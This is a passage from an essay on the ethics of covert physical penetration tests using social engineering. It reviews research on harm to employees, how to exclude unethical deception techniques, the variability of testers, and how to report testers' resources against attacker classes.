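Some people reasonably object that covert tests humiliate employees for being kind. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) warn in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* that badly run tests can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. An employee who feels tricked may also be slower to report a real mistake, which would make the company less secure.

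Dimkov and his colleagues developed two methods to reduce the harm and tried them out over two years. In both, the tester tries to get an object from its custodian, the employee who looks after it. In the first method, the custodian knows about the test and can help run it, so the test mainly examines the surroundings and other staff. In the second, the custodian doesn't know, which is more realistic but involves more deception. A company can start with the first method and use the second only for what the first can't test.

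In *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, Archibald and Renaud (2019) reviewed known deception techniques and excluded those that broke a list of ethical principles. A company could do the same before hiring testers, ruling out, for example, threats of dismissal and invented family emergencies, even though criminals may use both. This makes the test less realistic, but distressing an employee is hard to justify just to learn that people respond to a crisis.

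A company can also measure how a test affects staff. CREST's *Simulated Phishing and Employee Cybersecurity Behaviour (SPEC)* (2020) studied trust in the organisation, fairness, stress and the feeling of being monitored, alongside security awareness. That experiment was about fake emails, but the same questions would suit a survey after a physical test.

The Twente results are a good argument against blaming individuals. More than half of untrained employees gave a stranger their key, so an employee who does the same in a test has done nothing unusual. Disciplining that person would barely change the next stranger's chances of getting a key. It would be more useful to give staff an easy way to check a stranger's story and to thank those who report the tester.

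Another objection, that a test measures only the tester's skill, is partly true of a single visit by a gifted impostor, but the key experiment used 31 different visitors. The telephone experiment used four callers, all bachelor's students aged 21 to 24, and Bullée and colleagues found no significant difference between them. With only 48 calls, they could have missed a moderate difference, but the results clearly didn't depend on years of practice.

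The testers' skill matters more when they fail to get in than when they succeed. If two students can't get into a data hall, that is some evidence that amateurs can't, but almost none that a state agency with a year to prepare can't. The test report should therefore record how many people took part, how long they had, what they spent and what the company told them beforehand. Readers can then compare the team with RAND's classes of attacker and avoid treating a result against OC1 as evidence of protection against OC4.
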